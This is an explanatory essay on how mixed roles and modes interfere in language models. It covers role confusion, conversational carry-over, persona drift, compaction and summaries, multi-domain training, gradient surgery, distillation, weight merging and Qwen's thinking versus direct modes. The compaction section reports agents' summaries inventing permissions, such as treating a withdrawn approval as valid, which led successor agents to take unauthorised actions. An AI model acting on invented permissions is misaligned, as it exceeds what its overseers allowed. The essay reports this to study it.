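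In a short conversation about gardening, the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b scored 85% on this measure with the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% when the researchers marked the whole conversation as user text. Style mattered far more than markers. Across four models, text written like a user's message still scored 76% to 88% as user text when marked as tool output. For system instructions, position mattered most. The further a token was from the start of the context, the less the model represented it as a system instruction, with or without system markers.

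Ye and colleagues argue that roles exist so that competing objectives can be optimised separately. Reasoning, for example, benefits from false starts and backtracking, while a final answer should be short and clean. A single reward for both would penalise useful exploration, but giving reasoning its own role lets training treat them differently. On this view, role confusion lets the objectives mix again. Ye and colleagues added this theory after the conference version of the paper and didn't test it with their probes.

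If modes work like roles, a line announcing review mode may have less influence than many pages that sound like a builder. This is only an analogy, because the probes measured built-in roles in models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, not modes set by a prompt. Labels may also matter more in other models. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) replaced GPT-5.2's earlier replies with unrelated text. In one new reply, the model apologised for the "unrelated garbage text" in "my earlier replies", although the text was nothing like its own style.

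### Carry-over in newer models

Research on task switches within a conversation began with a 2024 study by Gupta and colleagues. The effect of a switch depended heavily on its direction. Doing another task first often hurt performance on algebra, but it never changed accuracy in judging film reviews by more than about 5%. Neither the length of the earlier answers nor the apparent difference between the tasks explained the losses well.

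*Multimodal Task Interference* found an even stronger effect of direction in GPT-4.1-mini. After three text tasks, the model scored 30% lower on image tasks than after three examples of the same image task. Switching from image tasks to text tasks lowered its score by 3%. The software company would likewise need to test the switch from build to review separately from the switch back.

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, carry over from their own replies. In each conversation, a user revealed one task bit by bit. When the researchers replaced all the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and had it write the final answer again, the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

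Some effects were much larger than the average. The researchers then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. With about six replacements per conversation, some would have helped by chance, but in a control with Qwen3-14B, editing helped more than rerunning the conversation.

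In ordinary chats, Huang and colleagues found harmful carry-over in 14.3% of GPT-5.2's turns. In one example, a user asked for code that plotted data with one method and later asked for a different method. The model kept a setting from the first method, which introduced a bug. For the 96 turns with the three most common kinds of carry-over, the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. The problem disappeared in all 96, so context length was probably not the cause, but some of the errors might have disappeared on any second attempt.

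These experiments edited the conversation history, while Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, kept the history and changed the system prompt, which is closer to swapping one mode's rules for another's. A software fault had made Paul, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, lose its persona instructions after the first turn. In the paper's experiments, agents that received the instructions on every turn did not fail in any of 20 sessions. When the instructions were missing and the conversation so far consisted of automated status checks, the agent failed in 37 of 40 sessions, often by referring to Paul as someone else.

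But when the conversation already contained a lot of the persona, the agent stayed in character in all 20 sessions after the instructions disappeared. Deleting the build rules from a system prompt might therefore not end build mode if the conversation is full of building.

The change can also be hard to notice. Of 18 agents that had failed and then seemed to return to normal, only one still identified itself as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had received the instructions throughout. The experiment tested one model and did not replace the old persona with a new one that had conflicting aims.

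Drift also depends on the subject of the conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that models drifted only slightly from their usual assistant persona in conversations about coding and writing, and most in therapy-like and philosophical ones. So this kind of drift was a greater risk in Cheng's emotional mode than it would be in a coding agent.

### Clearing, summarising or starting a new agent

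A program can deal with carry-over by clearing the conversation when the mode changes, replacing it with a summary, or starting a new agent.

| Remedy | What the next mode receives | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the conversation | Its own rules and the current request | It lacks information it needs |
| Summarise the conversation | Its own rules and a summary of earlier work | The summary omits facts or adds false ones |
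| Start a new agent | Its own rules and whatever the handover contains | The same as above, depending on the handover |

Clearing the history removes the most carry-over. In the chats that Huang and colleagues studied, the model could answer 36.4% of users' follow-up messages without any history, but deleting the history every time made the answers much worse overall. Keeping the user's messages and reducing each earlier reply to one sentence worked best, and was often better than keeping everything. A program can also clear only part of the history, such as old tool results. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) cites a report by Anthropic that doing so improved performance on an internal search test by 29%.

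Agents that run for a long time usually rely on *compaction*, in which the model summarises its progress and the program starts a fresh context with that summary. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that the usual triggers are the length of the context or a fixed interval. Compaction may therefore not happen when the mode changes. It can also lose useful work. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) describes coding agents that have to rediscover what they had just learned.

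Summaries can also introduce false permissions. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) compared agents' summaries with a record of what the agents were allowed to do. In a test of two small open models, 1.2% and 2.4% of the summaries contained restrictions that the record didn't support, and 0.1% and 1.3% contained unsupported permissions. One summary presented an approval as valid after the person had withdrawn it.

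When Chu replaced such permissions with neutral text, the number of runs with an unauthorised action fell from 24 to 7 out of 120, although this analysis was not part of the original plan. The planned test of false restrictions found no clear effect on the next agent. Replacing the vague sentence "Some actions need approval" with one that explained where requirements come from cut the rate of false restrictions from 1.8% to 0.3% on new tasks.

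A build-mode summary that wrongly lists a merge as approved could mislead a reviewer in the same way, and would be just as likely to mislead a new agent that received it. The two remedies differ little anyway. The compaction prompt in *RECAP* (2026) has the model write its summary "for another agent", even though the same model may continue the work.

For the software company, what the reviewer is given probably matters more than whether it counts as a new agent. When review begins, a program could clear the build conversation and supply the code change, the original request and the test results. It could take these from the project's records, so the handover would leave out the builder's account of its own work. The reviewer could look up anything else it needed in the project files.

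One agent with a cleared context would then differ from a new agent on the same model only in authority. Neither clearing the context nor starting a new agent would remove leakage that training had built into the weights.

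## Training one model on several domains or merging specialists

If the software company trained its own models, it could train one model for both building and reviewing, or a *specialist* (a model trained for only one job or subject) for each. The closest evidence comes from models trained on subjects such as maths, chat and code.

### Maths and chat in one model

In reinforcement learning, a model answers many prompts, a program or a second model scores the answers, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-7B this way on maths problems and general chat. Correct maths answers earned a point, and a second model graded the chat replies.

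They trained one specialist in maths and one in chat, then tried two ways of combining the subjects. The model either finished one subject before starting the other (sequential training) or saw both in every batch (mixed training). Each subject got two passes through about 8,000 prompts. The scores below are averages over three maths tests and three chat tests. One of the chat tests is scored from −100 to 100, so the chat averages are not percentages.

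| Training | Maths | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Maths only | 61.3 | 3.3 |
| Chat only | 54.8 | 47.9 |
| Maths, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 |
| Chat, then maths | 60.4 | 41.0 |
| Mixed | 58.9 | 38.0 |
| Mixed, with global gradient surgery | 58.7 | 49.4 |
| Mixed, with modular gradient surgery | 60.0 | 50.6 |

With plain mixing, interference was 2.4 points on maths and 9.9 on chat. Even when 90% of the prompts were maths, the mixed model did worse at maths than the maths specialist.

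Sequential training caused two problems. The first was forgetting, where training on the second subject worsened performance on the first. On Llama-3.1-8B, the chat score was 31.0 when chat came last and −0.1 when maths came last. The second was what Cai and colleagues call rigidity, where training on the first subject limits how much the model can learn from the second. Maths training tends to concentrate the model's probability on fewer possible next words, while chat training tends to spread it out, so a model already trained on maths tried a narrower range of replies when chat training began.

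The results also depended on how long each stage lasted. With four passes of chat followed by two of maths, Qwen scored 61.6 on maths and 47.2 on chat, close to the scores of both specialists in the table. Two more passes of maths lowered the chat score to 40.3.

Nearly all the chat loss under plain mixing came from AlpacaEval, where a judge compares replies with GPT-4's and the score fell from 57.2 to 26.2. The mixed model beat the chat specialist on another chat test (47.1 against 44.7) and came within a point of it on creative writing.

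The choice of baseline also matters here, because the mixed model saw about twice as many prompts as either specialist. When the chat specialist trained for four passes, and so saw about as many prompts as the mixed model, it scored 58.7 on maths and 50.7 on chat. Compared with that specialist, plain mixing was almost no better at maths and much worse at chat.

### When two gradients disagree

Cai and colleagues attribute the losses in mixed training to conflicting gradients. A task's *gradient* has one number for each weight in the model and gives the direction in which a small change to the weights would improve performance on the task fastest.

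Take a model with only two weights. Suppose the maths gradient is (4, 1) and the chat gradient is (−1, 1). Both tasks improve if the second weight goes up, but maths improves if the first weight goes up and chat improves if it goes down. To measure the overall agreement, multiply the matching entries and add the results, which gives the *dot product*:

(4 × −1) + (1 × 1) = −3

A negative dot product means that a small step along one task's gradient makes the other task worse. Ordinary mixed training adds the gradients, which gives a step of (3, 2). The dot product of this step with each task's gradient estimates how much the step improves that task. For maths it is 3 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 14, a large improvement, and for chat it is 3 × (−1) + 2 × 1 = −1, so chat gets slightly worse.

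*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) introduced a way to avoid this. When two gradients **g**₁ and **g**₂ have a negative dot product, the method removes from each the part that points against the other:

**g**₁′ = **g**₁ − (**g**₁·**g**₂ / |**g**₂|²) **g**₂

and the same for **g**₂ with the roles swapped. Geometrically, it projects each gradient onto the plane perpendicular to the other (with two weights, the plane is just a line). The maths gradient becomes (4, 1) + 1.5 × (−1, 1) = (2.5, 2.5). The chat gradient becomes (−1, 1) + (3/17) × (4, 1) ≈ (−0.29, 1.18). Their sum is about (2.21, 3.68), and its estimated effect is 12.5 on maths and 1.5 on chat, so both improve.

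Cai and colleagues calculated separate gradients for maths and chat during training, then took the cosine of the angle between them (the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths). It is −0.51 in the example. In their models the cosine was often negative, and it varied between modules, the blocks that make up each layer of the network. Global surgery applies the projection to the whole model, so a conflict in one block alters the update everywhere. Modular surgery applies the projection to each block separately.

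Across all the tests, including general knowledge and instruction following, modular surgery raised Qwen's average from 40.4 to 44.9 and Llama's from 25.9 to 30.2. Global surgery did nearly as well, at 44.2 and 30.1. When the researchers added instruction following as a third training subject, modular surgery still improved Llama's results by 5.3 points, but Qwen's by only 0.4. Plain mixing had also improved with the third subject, and Qwen's chat score under it rose from 38.0 to 49.3.

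A negative dot product describes only one small step from the model's current weights. It doesn't show that the two objectives' final scores must trade off, because other weights might be good at both. With modular surgery, Qwen scored within 1.3 points of the maths specialist and higher than the two-pass chat specialist.

### Surgery or better weights

In the two-weight example, multiplying the maths gradient by about 1.18 and the chat gradient by 2.5 before adding them also gives the step (2.21, 3.68). So gradient surgery here has the same effect as counting chat about twice as heavily as maths, which a designer could do simply by including more chat prompts.

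Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, argue that methods for balancing tasks generally reach no better trade-offs than changing the mix of training data does. They trained models to translate English into both French and Chinese, and varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90%. Plotting each model's loss on French against its loss on Chinese gave a curve of the best trade-offs. Gradient surgery and four other such methods all produced models on that curve. In most training runs, the weights these methods implicitly gave each language barely changed.

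Romanian had about 600,000 training examples and French about 41 million. Plain training with a fixed split of about 30 to 70 gave the best results on both languages. The special methods settled near equal weights and did worse.

Xin and colleagues also say that earlier papers might have found gains just because their baselines were poorly tuned. Results depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Searching only a few learning rates produced six to seven times as much variation as rerunning the same settings with a different random seed.

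*Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) notes that equal fixed weights often match gradient-based methods, which use more memory. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) cites a comparison in which avoiding competition between gradients made performance worse. But good weights are hard to find. According to *AutoScale* (2025), even the more efficient searches need several training runs and more compute than using a specialized method directly.

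The critics tested small models on translation and image tasks, where the training examples come with correct outputs. Reinforcement learning on a language model could behave differently. The added training time does differ, since calculating separate gradients slowed Xin and colleagues' training from about 12 steps a second to 5, whereas the projections took Cai and colleagues 163 seconds in a run of about 30 hours. Modular surgery also in effect gives the tasks different weights in different blocks, which no fixed mix can do.

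Cai and colleagues give stronger evidence that gradients conflict than that surgery is the best remedy. Their experiment does not settle the critics' main objection, because they tried several ratios of maths to chat but mostly took their other settings from earlier papers instead of tuning them for each method. Global surgery also performed nearly as well as modular surgery without treating the blocks separately, and the gain on Qwen nearly vanished when the mix changed.

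### Training specialists, then one student

A more common remedy in 2026 is to train the specialists separately and combine them afterwards. *Replay, Don't Resample* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the usual recipe for frontier models. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), Shanghai AI Laboratory's report on a 397-billion-parameter model for scientific work, says that training on very different tasks together can cause conflicts and keep the model from making full use of each task's feedback. The laboratory therefore trained one specialist in reasoning and another in working with tools over long tasks, then used both to teach a single model.

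Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MOPD*, published a small version of the recipe in full, using a model with 3 billion parameters.

1. They trained the model on example answers in maths, code and instruction following. Every later model started from this checkpoint.
2. They made three copies and gave each one reinforcement learning in a single subject. These specialists became the teachers.
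3. They made a fourth copy, the student, and had it answer prompts from all three subjects. A label on each prompt determined which teacher would grade the answer.
4. The teacher read the student's answer and calculated how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. Training then moved the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The last two steps are called *on-policy distillation*. "On-policy" means that the student learns from answers it wrote itself, so the teacher's feedback covers the mistakes it actually makes. The feedback on a token is

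log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the feedback is log(0.6/0.3) ≈ 0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.1, the feedback is about −1.10, and the token becomes less likely. Gao and colleagues calculate this feedback for the student's 16 most likely tokens at each position and give more weight to the more probable ones.

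An answer thousands of tokens long therefore gets feedback on every token, while ordinary reinforcement learning often gives one score for the whole answer. The recipe also works at much larger scales. Gao and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V4 learned from more than ten teacher models and Kimi K3 from nine.

### What merging loses

Gao and colleagues measured what share of the specialists' gain over the shared checkpoint each single model kept. The last column lists these shares.

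| Model | Maths | Code | Instructions | Average | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared checkpoint | 17.95 | 17.60 | 41.46 | 25.67 | 0% |
| Three specialists, each on its own subject | 24.24 | 21.73 | 51.08 | 32.35 | 100% |
| Mixed reinforcement learning | 21.64 | 18.78 | 46.45 | 28.96 | 49.3% |
| Specialists' weight changes added together | 22.34 | 22.44 | 46.60 | 30.46 | 71.7% |
| Ordinary distillation from three teachers | 21.26 | 19.26 | 43.64 | 28.05 | 35.6% |
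| Open-MOPD | 22.42 | 21.73 | 49.58 | 31.24 | 83.4% |

Ordinary distillation did worse than mixed reinforcement learning, the method it is meant to improve on. Most of the loss, 3.50 points, came from putting the three subjects into one student. Distillation itself caused little of it, since three separate students with one teacher each averaged 31.55.

To test whether conflict between the teachers was the cause, Gao and colleagues had all three teachers grade the same answers. The teachers disagreed strongly on only 0.62% of tokens, and removing the tokens with the most disagreement lowered the student's average by 0.5 to 0.75 points.

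The main problem was answer length. Instruction-following prompts made up 20.3% of the total, but their answers averaged 409 tokens, compared with about 10,500 for maths and code. Because every token counted equally, instruction following supplied about 1% of the training signal. Open-MOPD starts by weighting the three subjects equally, then shifts weight towards whichever subject has the largest remaining gap between student and teacher. It also updates the student's side of the comparison more often.

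The rise from 35.6% to 83.4% overstates the effect of these changes because the final version also used larger batches of answers. With the larger batches alone, ordinary distillation averaged 29.28, or about 54% of the specialists' gain, so the fair comparison is between 54% and 83%.

These results don't rule out gradient conflict, because the weight changes that improve maths can make instruction following worse even when teachers agree about the wording of a maths answer. But a better balance between subjects recovered most of the lost performance, as we would expect if Xin and colleagues are right. Someone who saw only the fall in instruction following could easily have blamed conflicting objectives.

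Yue and colleagues found a smaller loss on tasks where models used tools to do maths, search for information and query databases. Their specialists scored 59.3 on average, a student distilled from them 58.1, and a model trained with mixed reinforcement learning 52.5. The comparison favours the specialists because each trained on 512 answers in its subject at every step, while the mixed model trained on only 192 per subject. On the same eight processors, the three specialists took 66.5 hours in total and distillation took about 29 more, while the mixed model took 22.

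The student also picked up the search specialist's habit of running out of allowed turns. The specialist did so in about 60% of its attempts by the end of its training, and the student did so in about 80% from step 50 onwards. Yue and colleagues avoided this by training the student on the specialists' old training records in their original order. This method averaged 58.6 and took 9 hours. Shuffling the records lowered the score by 0.6 points, perhaps because the student then had to learn from advanced specialists before it was ready.

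### Adding weights together

Specialists that started from the same checkpoint can also be merged without further training. The simplest method, task arithmetic, adds each specialist's weight changes to the original weights:

merged weights = original + maths changes + code changes

The maths changes then also apply when the model is writing code, which can damage its performance. Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of damage in *Learning Not to Interfere*, using eight vision models with different specialities. When they added the changes from seven of the models to the eighth, which recognised digits in photographs, its accuracy fell from 97.6% to 41.0%. They then retrained the seven so that each kept its own skill but behaved like the original model on the other tasks' images. With those changes added instead, the eighth model scored 94.9%.

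*Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) merges a maths specialist and a code specialist without further training. The method records the inputs to every layer as each specialist answers problems in its own subject. For each layer, it then solves algebraically for the weights that best reproduce the maths specialist's outputs on the maths inputs and the code specialist's outputs on the code inputs. The merged model averaged 61.1 over seven tests, compared with 59.8 for the maths specialist and 53.6 for the code specialist.

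That is a fair comparison if a company can run only one model. If it can run both specialists and send each question to the right one, the average would be 62.8, about 1.8 points above the merged model's. The merged model trailed the relevant specialist on five of the seven tests, matched it on one and beat it on one.

### A student that beats its specialists

A single model can surpass the specialists that teach it. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained four specialists on different puzzles and used them to teach one student, which outperformed each specialist on that specialist's own puzzle.

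| Method | Knights and Knaves | Quantum Lock | String Manipulation | Countdown | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four specialists | 57.50 | 46.58 | 32.00 | 42.50 | 44.65 |
| Mixed reinforcement learning | 64.90 | 43.91 | 35.90 | 46.00 | 47.68 |
| Ordinary distillation | 57.10 | 37.70 | 35.50 | 42.10 | 43.10 |
| Reverse distillation | 80.70 | 59.68 | 39.70 | 55.00 | 58.77 |

In ordinary distillation, the student tries to match the teacher, which tends to hold it at the teacher's level. In reverse distillation, the student learns from whether its own answers are correct. The teacher only affects the size of the steps. Park and colleagues compare the teacher before and after its own training to find the direction **d** in which its preferences moved, with **d** scaled to length 1. They then enlarge the part of the student's gradient **g** that lies along that direction:

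new gradient = **g** + 0.5 (**d**·**g**) **d**

If **g** is (3, 2) and **d** is (1, 0), the new gradient is (4.5, 2). If **g** points against the teacher's direction, the method enlarges the opposing part too, but phases this in gradually. A student that finds a better solution than its teacher's can therefore keep moving towards it.

The student had 8 billion parameters and the specialists had 4 billion, so part of its lead may come from its size. But Park and colleagues also trained separate 8-billion-parameter models on each puzzle. With ordinary reinforcement learning, these averaged 41.81, compared with 47.68 for the single model trained on all four puzzles. With reverse distillation, they averaged 55.18, compared with 58.77. At equal model size, training on all the puzzles together therefore raised the average score by 5.9 and 3.6 points. The shared model took twice as many training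 steps as each separate one, but only a quarter of its examples came from each puzzle, so it trained on about half as many examples of each. Each score is an average of several measurements taken during training, so it partly reflects how fast the model learned.

Sharing may have helped because all four puzzles call for careful reasoning to reach an answer that a program can check. Maths and chat have less in common, since a good chat reply can take many forms.

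### Separate in training, together in use

A company can train a different number of models than it deploys. For example, it could train a builder and a reviewer separately, tune each one's rewards without affecting the other, and then distil both into one model that is cheaper to run. That model could run as one agent with two modes or as two agents with the same blind spots. Two specialists trained from the same checkpoint would probably share many blind spots too.

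Merging a builder and a reviewer could be harder than merging maths and code specialists. In the distillation experiments, a prompt's subject determined which teacher to follow, and the student could usually recognise a maths problem from its text, but a builder and a reviewer read the same code. Yang and colleagues prove that when two specialists' inputs look the same to a layer, the best merged layer averages the specialists' changes. Averaging a builder that finishes features with a reviewer that rejects them might produce a model that does neither job well.

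The prompt would therefore have to specify the role, for example in a line naming the mode, and the student would need training on the same code under both instructions.

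## Qwen's thinking and direct-answer modes

Alibaba's Qwen team trains models to answer questions in two ways. In *thinking mode*, the model reasons at length before it answers, while in *direct mode* it is supposed to answer straight away. The objectives conflict because longer reasoning tends to make answers more accurate, but a direct answer should be short and use little compute. The team put both modes in one model in April 2025, split them into separate models that July, and returned to one model in 2026.

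### From one model to two and back

| Release | Date | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 29 April 2025 | Both modes in each model |
| Qwen3-2507 | 21 July to 6 August 2025 | A separate model for each mode |
| Qwen3.5 | 2026 | Both modes in each model |

According to Qwen's release notes, Qwen3 came in eight sizes, from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. Qwen3-2507 updated three of these sizes, each with an Instruct model that has only the direct mode and a Thinking model that has only the thinking mode. Qwen's documentation attributes the split to "input from the community and insights from further research". The programmer Simon Willison called the split a reversal at the time (*Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, 2025).

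Qwen3.5 uses thinking mode by default, but developers can turn it off, according to Qwen's page for the largest model in the series. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a test of models that read images and video, lists the later Qwen3.8-27B as also having both modes, along with a setting for reasoning effort.

### How the switch works

In thinking mode, Qwen3 writes its reasoning in a block with a marker at each end, then writes the answer. There are two ways to turn this off. A user can type a short command in a message, and the model follows the most recent one. The developer's program can also begin the model's reply with an empty thinking block, so that the model goes straight to the answer. The model can still reason in the answer itself.

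Qwen3.5 no longer officially supports changing the mode with a command typed in the user's message, which leaves the program's setting as the way to switch.

Developers can also choose a middle option between the two modes by setting a *thinking budget*, which limits how much the model reasons. When the reasoning reaches the limit, the program stops it, inserts a note that time is short, and closes the thinking block. The model then answers from its unfinished reasoning. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Qwen never trained the model to answer this way, and the ability emerged from training on both modes.

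A limited thinking budget doesn't always give a result between those of no thinking and unlimited thinking. In *Sanzaru* (2026), teams of Qwen-3.8-Flash agents solved a puzzle about a bomb in 20.4% of attempts with thinking off, 30.6% with a budget of 4,096 tokens and 59.7% with no limit, with 216 attempts per setting. Fewer teams ran out of time with the limited budget than with thinking off (41 vs. 75), but more took a wrong action (109 vs. 97).

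Direct mode can also differ from thinking mode with a budget of zero. For Qwen3.5, the two prompts are identical. For Qwen3.8-27B and several other models, the prompts differ by a line or a flag, and *S1Arena-MM* found that a zero budget lowered accuracy by 2.0 to 6.4 points compared with direct mode.

### How Qwen trained both modes

The largest Qwen3 models went through four stages of training after they had learned to predict text:

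1. The model learned from long worked solutions to problems in maths, code, logic and science. An earlier Qwen reasoning model had written them.
2. Reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers improved its reasoning. The 235-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a US school maths contest with 30 problems, rose from 70.1 to 85.1.
3. In *thinking-mode fusion*, the model trained on a mixture of thinking and direct examples. The direct examples covered tasks such as coding, translation and creative writing, and each began with an empty thinking block.
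4. More reinforcement learning, on over 20 kinds of task, rewarded the model for helpful answers and for obeying the mode command, among other things.

In the third stage, Qwen had the second-stage model write the thinking examples itself and kept only the acceptable ones, so that the new training wouldn't weaken the reasoning the model had already learned. Some conversations contained several mode commands in random places, to teach the model to follow the most recent one. The smaller models skipped the four stages and learned from a larger model's answers in both modes, which took a tenth of the computing time.

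The finished 235-billion-parameter model scored 85.7 on AIME 2024 in thinking mode, about the same as after the second stage. Adding a direct mode therefore did no visible harm on this test, though the fourth stage could have made up for a loss in the third. The model scored 40.1 on AIME 2024 in direct mode, but the two modes scored nearly the same on a test of following instructions (83.4 for thinking and 83.2 for direct).

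These figures don't measure interference, which would take a thinking-only and a direct-only model with the same starting point and training budget.

### Lin's explanation for the split

Junyang Lin, the Qwen team's former lead, describes the split in the essay *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*. At the beginning of 2025, many on the team wanted a single model that would automatically adjust how much it reasoned for each question. Qwen3 was a step towards this, but Lin writes that the team "did not get everything right" when it tried to combine the modes while also improving its training data.

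Lin says the data was the hard part. Companies use direct models for large volumes of routine work, such as rewriting text, labelling items and extracting information. They want short answers in exactly the right format, with little delay. Training for thinking rewards a model for spending more tokens on hard problems and exploring alternatives. If developers merge the two kinds of data carelessly, Lin says, the result is usually "mediocre in both directions". The thinking becomes bloated and indecisive, and the direct answers become less crisp, less reliable and more expensive.

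Many customers still wanted cheap direct answers for batch work, and separate models let the team work on each mode's data and training problems more cleanly.

Lin also reports that other companies instead combined the two modes in one model. Anthropic introduced Claude 3.7 Sonnet as able to give ordinary answers or think for longer, and argued that reasoning should be an integrated ability rather than a separate model. GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 also combined the modes. Lin thinks a good merger would offer a smooth range of effort, ideally chosen by the model, rather than "two awkwardly stitched personalities".

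The essay contains no measurements, and Lin mentions commercial demand as well as training difficulties. It is good evidence of why the team split the models, but not of how much harm sharing one model did.

### A controlled comparison

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured that harm on a smaller scale in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*. They trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 80,000 maths examples each. One version saw only thinking examples, one saw only direct examples, and the third, the hybrid, saw a 5:4 mixture of the two with a command indicating the mode. They tested the models on AIME 2024 and MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, and counted words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", which often appear when a model reconsiders its work.

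| Test | Model and mode | Accuracy | Average tokens | Reflective words in all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Thinking only | 86.7% | 4,341 | 99,149 |
| MATH500 | Hybrid, thinking | 86.1% | 4,539 | 105,655 |
| MATH500 | Direct only | 53.1% | 430 | 0 |
| MATH500 | Hybrid, direct | 77.4% | 2,971 | 64,622 |
| AIME 2024 | Thinking only | 33.3% | 12,325 | 14,460 |
| AIME 2024 | Hybrid, thinking | 29.3% | 12,615 | 15,217 |
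| AIME 2024 | Direct only | 2.3% | 583 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | Hybrid, direct | 5.0% | 854 | 1 |

In thinking mode, the hybrid scored 0.5 points below the thinking specialist on MATH500 and 4.0 points below it on AIME, where 4 points is little more than one problem. Its thinking was only 2% to 5% longer. The gaps were this small despite the hybrid training on only about 44,000 thinking examples, compared with the specialist's 80,000.

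In direct mode, interference on accuracy was negative. The hybrid scored 24.3 points higher than the direct specialist on MATH500, but its answers were almost seven times as long. Wang and colleagues attribute this to *reasoning leakage*, in which the model reasons in its visible answer even in direct mode.

The leakage probably explains most of the improvement in accuracy. Suppose the hybrid ignored the command on some share of the problems and answered those as it would in thinking mode, but otherwise answered like the direct specialist. To get an average of 2,971 tokens, that share would have to be

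(2,971 − 430) / (4,539 − 430) ≈ 62%

Accuracy would then be 53.1 + 0.62 × (86.1 − 53.1) ≈ 73.6%, not far below the 77.4% that the researchers measured. Direct-mode answers also contained 61% as many reflective words as thinking-mode answers, which is consistent with this split. The real answers may not divide so cleanly, but a user who chose direct mode to save money would still have paid for a lot of thinking.

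The comparison therefore supports only half of Lin's account. Sharing made the direct mode longer and more expensive, as Lin says, but hardly affected the thinking mode. It weakened control over the direct mode without making its answers less accurate. However, the model was small and trained only on maths examples. The tests didn't cover the routine business tasks that Lin has in mind, where extra reasoning could break the required format without improving the answer.

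The amount of leakage is also uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, a hybrid model that also trained on 80,000 mixed examples averaged only 1,086 tokens in direct mode on MATH500, with 63.2% accuracy. The paper's descriptions of the starting model also differ, which might explain the gap.

Reasoning also leaks into the direct answers of Qwen's own models. On MATH500, Qwen3-8B averaged 958 tokens in direct mode, compared with 703 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no thinking mode. Another language model read direct-mode answers from three Qwen3 models and found reasoning in 92% to 100% of them. Those percentages may overstate the problem, since at least one of the test questions began by asking the model to reason step by step.

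### Changing the data mix and the order

Wang and colleagues found several ways to reduce leakage:

- **More examples.** With 140,000 training examples, direct answers on MATH500 averaged 776 tokens, close to the length before hybrid training.
- **Different questions for each mode.** Direct answers were shorter when the thinking and direct examples did not use the same questions.
- **A larger share of direct examples.** This shortened direct answers and had little effect on accuracy in either mode.
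- **Thinking first, then both.** With 20,000 examples, training on thinking before training on the mixture cut direct answers on MATH500 from 2,214 tokens to 870, and on AIME from 5,654 to 1,847.

The last result supports the order Qwen used. Wang and colleagues suggest that thinking examples dominate mixed training because they provide much more training signal. If the model has already learned to reason, the second phase only has to teach it when to reason. They didn't test this explanation, but it resembles the finding in multi-teacher distillation that subjects with long answers can crowd out subjects with short ones.

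They then combined the larger dataset with the two-phase order. On MATH500, direct answers became 46% shorter while accuracy stayed at about 63%. But on MMLU-STEM, a test of science and maths knowledge, direct accuracy fell from 81.0% to 60.6% as the average answer shrank from 2,014 tokens to 957. Reducing leakage can therefore remove reasoning the model needed to answer correctly.

In *Fusion Training for Mathematical Generalization in Large Language Models*, a student workshop paper at the ACL conference, Cao, Zhang and Bloem (2026) looked for harm in the other direction. They further trained Qwen3-4B on 1,500 thinking examples from difficult maths problems and between 375 and 6,000 direct examples from school maths. They tried training on the thinking examples first, training on the direct examples first, and alternating between the two.

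Averaged over the three orders, thinking accuracy fell from 22.4% with the fewest direct examples to 19.9% with the most, while direct accuracy rose from 68.5% to 70.1%. Across all combinations of mix and order, the two modes' accuracies had a correlation of −0.58, so higher direct accuracy tended to go with lower thinking accuracy.

The differences are small, however. Each test had 375 problems, so the fall in thinking accuracy amounts to about nine problems. Thinking answers also had a limit of 5,120 tokens, and some models may have lost points only because they ran out of space. The correlation alone doesn't show that either mode's improvement caused the other's decline.

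Alternating thinking and direct examples during training gave the best average results, but by less than a point. With equal numbers of examples, training on thinking examples first and direct examples second gave the worst results in both modes. Sequential training often causes forgetting. The finding is compatible with the result from Wang and colleagues, whose second phase contained both kinds of example instead of direct examples alone.

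### Path-Lock Expert

Better data reduced leakage but didn't remove it. *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that leakage persists partly because both modes use the same weights, and it gives each mode some weights of its own.

In each layer of a language model, a *feed-forward block* comes after attention and transforms the result at each token separately. Path-Lock Expert shares the attention but has one feed-forward block for each mode:

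1. The designer copies the feed-forward block in every layer, so that each layer has a thinking block and a direct block. The copies start out identical.
2. Before the model responds, a program finds the last mode command in the prompt. It selects the matching block in every layer and uses it for the whole response.
3. During training, a thinking example updates the shared attention and the thinking blocks. It leaves the direct blocks unchanged. A direct example does the reverse.

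With the normalisation steps left out, each layer calculates

**a** = **h** + Attention(**h**)

**h**′ = **a** + FeedForward_*m*(**a**)

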